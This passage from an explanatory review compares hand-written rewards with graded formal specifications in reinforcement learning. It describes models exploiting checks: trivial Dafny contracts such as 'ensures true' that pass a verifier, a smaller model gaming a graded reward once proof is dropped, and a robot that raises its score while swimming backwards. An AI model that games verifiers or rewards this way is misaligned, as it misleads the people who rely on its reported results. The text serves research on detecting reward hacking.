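The cowbell contract is a single short condition, and anyone who compared it with the task would probably have noticed the fault. But somebody would have to make that comparison for each of thousands of contracts. Because the contract was explicit, the fault was easy to diagnose once the model's answers had drawn attention to it. The repair was less precise, because Tan used another language model to decide which tasks were suspect and removed those tasks instead of correcting their contracts.

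### Rewarding a contract for what it rules out

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse task, in which a model writes the contract for a finished Dafny program. The verifier alone is a poor guide here, because a contract that demands nothing of the program is always provable. The model can write "ensures true", which every output satisfies, or "requires false", which permits no input, so the contract never applies.

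Huang and colleagues give 0.05 for a readable answer, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. Without a safeguard, a trivial contract such as "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious contract that compiled but couldn't be proved would earn 0.20. They give zero to trivial contracts and to answers that change the program or contain assumptions the verifier accepts without proof.

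These rules deal with loopholes the designers had foreseen. For contracts that are weak in less obvious ways, the other 0.50 of the reward depends on how many wrong outputs the contract rejects. The researchers ran each program on chosen inputs, replaced the correct outputs with wrong ones and recorded the pairs as tests. One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty:

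| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Rejected by "at least every element" | Rejected if the result must also be in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | No | No |

The first contract earns 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625, and the second earns 0.50 + 0.50 × 3/4 = 0.875. Both are provable, but the reward favors the more exact one. On a difficult set of programs, with eight attempts per program, the largest model in the study rejected 27% of wrong outputs, up from 21%. It also produced a provable contract for 17% of programs, up from 11%.

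The graded part of this reward was exploitable. When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring a proof, a smaller model rejected more wrong outputs (29% instead of 22% on a single attempt), but it produced fewer provable contracts than before this training began. The tests included only wrong outputs, so without the proof, nothing penalised a contract for also rejecting correct ones. A condition that no output can satisfy would pass every test. The share of wrong outputs rejected was a useful measure only among contracts that had already passed the proof, a strict true-or-false check.

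The tests also exposed a loophole in a contract that came with one of the datasets. The contract was for a program that searches a list for an item with a given name, and it required only that a match exist if the program reports one. A program that always reports "not found" satisfies this requirement. The contract rejected two of the eight wrong outputs in its test set.

However, SpecRL checks a contract against the program, so a contract that accurately describes a faulty program still scores well. To find the fault, someone has to compare the contract with the intended goal.

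### What changes when the score has degrees

A clause that omits part of the task is also a problem for a graded specification, and grading can make it worse. The cowbell contract required result ≥ 0. A true-or-false verifier gives the same reward to a correct program and one that returns 0, so training doesn't favour the correct one. Under robustness, the score is the result itself, so if the correct answer is 7, a program that returns a million scores far higher. Training would then push the model away from the right answer.

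Grading makes less difference to the farm contract, which required the result to equal the helper's value. The robustness of that condition is minus the distance between the two, so the highest possible score is 0, when they are equal. Calling the helper is still the easiest way to get that score.

Diagnosis would be harder with a robot than it was in Dafny. Tan could read a one-line program next to its contract. A robot's policy is usually a neural network, so a designer has to infer what it does from runs. The margins of the separate clauses help. If the clause about people has a margin of 29 in a crowded corridor, something is obviously wrong with the measurement. But the designer has to know that the corridor was crowded, which the score doesn't show.

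### Could the same be said of a reward in code?

A hand-written reward is also an explicit piece of text. If Tan had given the model 1 point for any result of at least 0, reading its answers would have revealed the fault just as quickly, and adding a condition would have been no harder. In the motorway simulation that Pan and colleagues studied, a short look at the trained agent was enough to explain why rewarding average speed had left one car waiting on the slip road. Booth and colleagues found that experts who write rewards often miss such faults beforehand, but Siu, Hurley, Greenman and their colleagues found that experts misjudge formulas too. None of the studies of formulas also gave participants a reward in code, so they can't show whether formulas or coded rewards are easier to check.

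The clearest advantage of a formula is that software can analyse it. A formula separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, so a program can look for a run that one version permits and another forbids, as PICK does, or check whether a clause could be satisfied vacuously. Such checks have limits, since Bacchiani's audit found few published formulas where changing one part would isolate its effect. A weighted sum ranks runs without marking any as acceptable, so before software can run such checks, the designer has to add a test for success, which is already close to writing a specification.

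With either kind of score, a designer can also train an agent in simulation and watch the highest-scoring runs before building anything. This can reveal faults in the clauses and in how they combine. It reveals measurement faults only if the simulator reproduces them. For the delivery robot, the simulator would have to include packing paper that can cover the lens.

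## What have direct comparisons of the two kinds of reward shown?

Since 2016, several research groups have compared agents trained on graded specifications with agents trained in other ways. The agents trained on specifications often learned faster, especially on tasks with several stages. But when one comparison scored agents on a measure hidden from them, those trained on hand-written rewards did better in nine of 12 environments. None of these studies measured exploitation directly, and some compared agents using the specification itself.

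### A robot arm and a toaster

Li and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons, training a simulated arm with three joints on two tasks. The simple task was to reach one goal past two obstacles, and the harder one was to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. For the harder task, one hand-written reward added 5 points for visiting the goals in the right order, and subtracted 5 for the wrong order and 2 for entering an obstacle. Another hand-written reward changed smoothly with the arm's distance from the next goal, the other goals and the obstacles.

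The comparison was fair to the hand-written rewards. Li and colleagues tried a grid of coefficients for the smooth rewards and reported the best result. They also trained with the hand-written rewards using a second algorithm, which learns from the reward at each step. They could not use this algorithm with the formula's reward, because that reward arrives only at the end of a run. They repeated the training with four random seeds in each case.

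The well-tuned smooth reward did about as well as the formula on the simple task, but the formula did much better on the ordered task. The reward that gave fixed points produced no useful policy on the ordered task because the arm so rarely received any points.

However, all these results are measured in the formula's own robustness. Li and colleagues scored the runs of agents trained on hand-written rewards by how well they satisfied the formula. They reasoned that returns on different scales can't be compared, and that only the formula has a fixed meaning. But this favours the agents that were trained on robustness. Suppose two delivery robots keep well away from people, and one stops 0.05 m from the shelf and the other 0.15 m. Their robustness is 0.15 and 0.05, so the first looks three times as good as the second, even though both deliver the goods in every run.

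Li and colleagues ran the toaster task on a real Baxter robot. They tuned the hand-written reward manually because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long. The robot succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when trained on the formula, but failed to learn the task with the hand-written reward because it never worked out when to open its gripper.

This result depends less on the formula than the learning curves do, since anyone can see whether the bread is in the slot. It still doesn't show that the failed policy exploited the hand-written reward. A high hand-written reward would mean that it did, while a low one would mean that training simply didn't work. Li and colleagues plot only the policy's robustness, so readers can't tell which happened. The hand-written reward was also awkward, because it rewarded the robot both for approaching the slot and for keeping away from the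 toaster, which contains the slot.

### A pole and a quadrotor

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared their repaired cart-and-pole formula with the usual reward of 1 for each balanced step. They trained an agent on each, using the same algorithm and settings, and averaged the results over several random seeds, but did not report how many. They measured how long each agent kept the pole up, to a maximum of 500 steps. This measure should favour the usual reward, because the two are almost identical. Even so, the agent trained on the formula balanced the pole for longer from early in training.

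The two rewards differed in more than their use of logic, though. The usual reward had only two values, while the formula's score could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula's score for each step also took later steps into account, within a window of up to 15 steps. Either difference could speed up learning, and a designer could build both into a hand-written reward. No one tuned the usual reward for this experiment, either.

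Their other task was to fly a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to a target point. The hand-written reward came from an earlier study, which gave distance from the target a weight of 0.004 and three other errors weights between 0.0002 and 0.0005. The formula required the drone to get within 5 cm of the target within 5 seconds and never rotate faster than 5° per second. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that the agent trained on the formula learned faster and reached a higher score. But they scored each agent by its own reward, rescaled from 0 to 1, so an agent that had found a way to exploit its reward would have scored especially well.

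### Twelve environments and a hidden measure

Adalat and Belardinelli avoided that problem by scoring every agent on "task completion", a number between 0 and 1 that they calculated at the end of each run and never gave to the agent. They compared a hand-written reward, a true-or-false specification and a graded specification in each of 12 standard environments. Most of the hand-written rewards came with the environments, though the researchers added a term for the cart's position in Cartpole. They trained each agent 10 times in the six environments with continuous motion and 500 times in the six grid worlds.

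The percentages below are average task completion over all of training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

| Environment | Task | Hand-written | True-or-false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing a two-part pendulum up | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | Balance a pole at a target position | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | Build up speed to climb a hill | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
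| Pendulum | Hold a pendulum upright | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a grid with holes | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | Reach a goal beside a cliff | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | Collect and drop off a passenger | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | Walk to the end of a course | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | Land softly on a pad | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | Reach a goal without entering water | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
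| Conveyor Belt | Save a vase from falling | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | Reach a goal without trapping a box | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded specification did better than the true-or-false one in every environment except Frozen Lake, so grading helped agents learn. It beat the hand-written rewards only in Mountain Car and Sokoban, and matched them in Frozen Lake.

Adalat and Belardinelli point out that their formulas used only what the agent could observe, while some of the supplied rewards used other information, which may make the comparison unfair to specifications. In Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake and Island Navigation, their "graded" specifications also had only true-or-false predicates, because distances on a small grid tended to draw agents towards obstacles. But hand-written rewards still led in seven of the other nine environments.

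The hidden measure has the opposite bias, because the researchers often built it from the formula's own predicates. In Cartpole, for example, it is the average of "balanced" and "at the goal", the specification's two predicates. This should help agents trained on the formula, yet those trained on the hand-written reward scored 11 points higher.

The measure is also only a proxy for the intended goal. In Bipedal Walker, half of the score depends on the robot's posture at the last moment and half on whether its speed is near 1 m/s. The software doesn't give the robot's position, so the measure leaves out whether the robot reached the end of the course. A robot that stood upright until time ran out would score 50%, about three times the best average in the table.

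Sokoban is the most relevant to exploitation because its designers made it to test whether agents avoid irreversible side effects. The formula included a clause against pushing the box to a wall or into a corner, and the graded agents scored 3 points higher. The true-or-false version of the formula gained nearly 2 of those points, so most of the small advantage did not come from grading.

### Satisfaction rates

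Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained agents on six tasks in two small simulated worlds, a grid with lettered cells and a flat area where a point moves continuously. Their full method combines robustness rewards with a curriculum, in which the agent practises parts of the specification before attempting the whole. They compared it with five alternatives, using 20 random seeds and 2 million training steps for each. The table gives the share of test runs that satisfied the specification.

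| Task | Full method | Robustness without curriculum | Best of three other specification-based methods | 1 point on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach a cell | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: red, then blue | 100% | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Grid: repeat that three times | 99% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Grid: reach a cell, avoid obstacles | 85% | 74% | 45% | 38% |
| Point: reach a target | 100% | 100% | 70% | 24% |
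| Point: reach a target, avoid hazards | 64% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

Only the last column resembles a hand-written reward, and it is the simplest one possible. It gives the agent nothing until the agent first completes the task, which rarely happens by chance on the longer tasks. The table therefore compares ways of using a specification and provides little evidence about carefully tuned weighted sums.

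The full method also needed tuning. On the last task, its success rate was zero without the penalty for unsafe moments, 20% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, 64% at 0.5 and 72% at 1.0. Results also varied widely between seeds. With the coefficient at 0.5, 8 of the 20 agents satisfied the specification in at least 90% of test runs, and 2 never did.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's measure is better than average robustness because it counts only whether a run satisfied the formula and gives no credit for extra margin. But both this measure and their lower bound on the probability of success are based on the formula, not the intended goal. The difference hardly matters in these worlds, because the software knows every position exactly and the task is by definition whatever the formula states. For the same reason, the experiments can't show what happens when a formula differs from what its author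 intended.

### When the formula and the goal disagree

The study by Singh and Saha shows how misleading a specification can be as a measure of performance. They compared five ways of calculating a specification's score and trained no agents on hand-written rewards. But they also recorded how far each robot travelled, which is close to the intended goal of moving forward as fast as possible. The table shows this distance alongside the average robustness margin, which they calculated with the ordinary minimum for every agent.

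| Robot | Rule used in training | Average margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Minimum | 0.37 | −1.6 |
| Swimmer | Arithmetic–geometric mean | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| Swimmer | Singh and Saha's rule | 0.37 | 7.2 |
| Walker | Minimum | 0.71 | 8.6 |
| Walker | Varnai and Dimarogonas's weighted average | 0.33 | −4.5 |
| Walker | Singh and Saha's rule | 0.59 | 18.7 |
| Ant | Minimum | 0.32 | 35.0 |
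| Ant | Singh and Saha's rule | 0.30 | 85.0 |

If Singh and Saha had ranked the agents by margin alone, the minimum would have beaten their own rule on the walker and the ant, even though the robots trained with the minimum travelled less than half as far. They explain that the margin of the whole formula usually equals the margin of its safety clauses, so moving faster doesn't raise it and may lower it.

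The swimmer trained with the minimum tied for the highest margin of any swimmer and satisfied the safety clauses in all 100 test runs, yet it swam backwards. The likely reason is that its graded specification requires only a forward speed above 0.1 at some moment in each stretch of 15 steps. A robot can meet that condition by surging forward briefly and drifting back the rest of the time. This swimmer had a higher margin but a worse result than the one trained on the arithmetic–geometric mean, which is the kind of reversal Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable proxy. Because the swimmer was trained to raise this margin, the result also fits the definition of exploitation, although Singh and Saha describe it only as a failure to produce a useful controller.

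Their results also show that a formula's thresholds can need as much tuning as weights. They varied how much forward progress a one-legged hopping robot had to make within a set time. The robot travelled 15.9 units with a threshold of 0.1 and 20.7 with a threshold of 0.5, but with thresholds of 1 and 2 it fell over in every test and made no progress. They also chose the settings for their own rule after experiments on these robots, but took the settings for the competing rules from earlier papers.

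### Better learning and less exploitation

An agent that satisfies a formula more often has learned the formula better. That helps a designer whose formula already captures the task, and most of these studies had no further aim. A higher satisfaction rate is evidence of less exploitation only if a separate measure shows that the agent serves the intended goal. Otherwise, an agent that has exploited the formula counts as a success. For example, a delivery robot with a covered camera lens would satisfy the clause about people 100% of the time.

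Judging robots by whether they satisfy a formula can also make hand-written rewards look exploitable when they are not. Suppose the formula requires 1 m of clearance, and a robot trained on a hand-written reward passes people slowly at 0.95 m without bothering anyone. It violates the formula in every run, but it may serve the goal as well as a robot that stays 1.05 m away.

### What a fair test would need

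A test of exploitation needs a measure of the intended goal that neither reward uses. For the delivery robot, researchers could count the parcels on the shelf, record the corridors with ceiling cameras, and ask people whether the robot had frightened or obstructed them. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) partly does this by separating the formulas that generate rewards from "evaluation formulas", which assess complete runs. Assessing complete runs could expose a reward that covers too short a period. But if both sets of formulas used the same camera, a covered lens would raise both scores.

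Both rewards should also get the same design effort. Researchers could randomly assign designers to write either a reward or a formula, and give everyone the same sensors, time and number of practice runs. Booth and colleagues' study of people writing rewards could serve as a model. It would help to have a third group write rewards by hand using thresholds and a minimum instead of a weighted sum. If that group did as well as the group with formulas, the benefit would come from the arithmetic rather than the formal language.

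Finally, researchers should strengthen optimisation in steps, by training for longer or using larger networks, and continue well past the point where agents first do the job. At each step they should record both the agent's own score and the separate measure of the goal. The invented figures below show why. Scores are percentages of the maximum. People steering the robot by hand deliver safely in 75% of runs.

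| Training steps | Hand-written score | Safe deliveries | Formula score | Safe deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 million | 70% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 100 million | 95% | 30% | 95% | 82% |

A study that stopped after 1 million steps would show only that the formula leads to faster learning. After 10 million, the two rewards would look almost equally good. The exploit appears in the last row, where the hand-written score keeps rising while deliveries fall far below what people achieve by steering. Only that policy counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A real test could just as easily show the opposite.

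No study described here meets all of these conditions:

| Study | Trains on a hand-written reward | Separate measure of the goal | Equal design effort | Optimisation strength raised in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Only in the toaster trials | Partly, with a search over coefficients in simulation | No |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | Yes | For the pole, but not the quadrotor | No | No |
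| Adalat and Belardinelli | Yes | Partly, since it often reuses the formula's predicates | No, mostly supplied rewards | No |
| Krsmanović and Finkbeiner | Only 1 point on completion | No | No | No |
| Singh and Saha | No | Yes, distance | No | For two robots, with one rule |

In the last of these, Singh and Saha extended training from 1 million steps to 1.5 million and then 2 million. The swimmer's distance rose from 7.2 to 12.6 and then 12.7, and it stayed safe in 99 of 100 tests each time. A running robot called HalfCheetah also went further on average, but its results became far more variable because its front leg sometimes hit its back leg at high speed. Neither robot's average distance fell, but doubling the training is only a small increase in optimisation strength. Bacchiani's experiment with the interruption button measured an unwanted action directly, but didn't include a hand-written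 penalty for it.

Researchers could build a fair test from Pan and colleagues' existing traffic simulation, which has a true reward separate from the proxy and includes neural networks of many sizes. One group of designers would write rewards for the merging car, and another would write graded specifications. Researchers could then train the larger networks on each and compare how often the car ended up waiting on the slip road.
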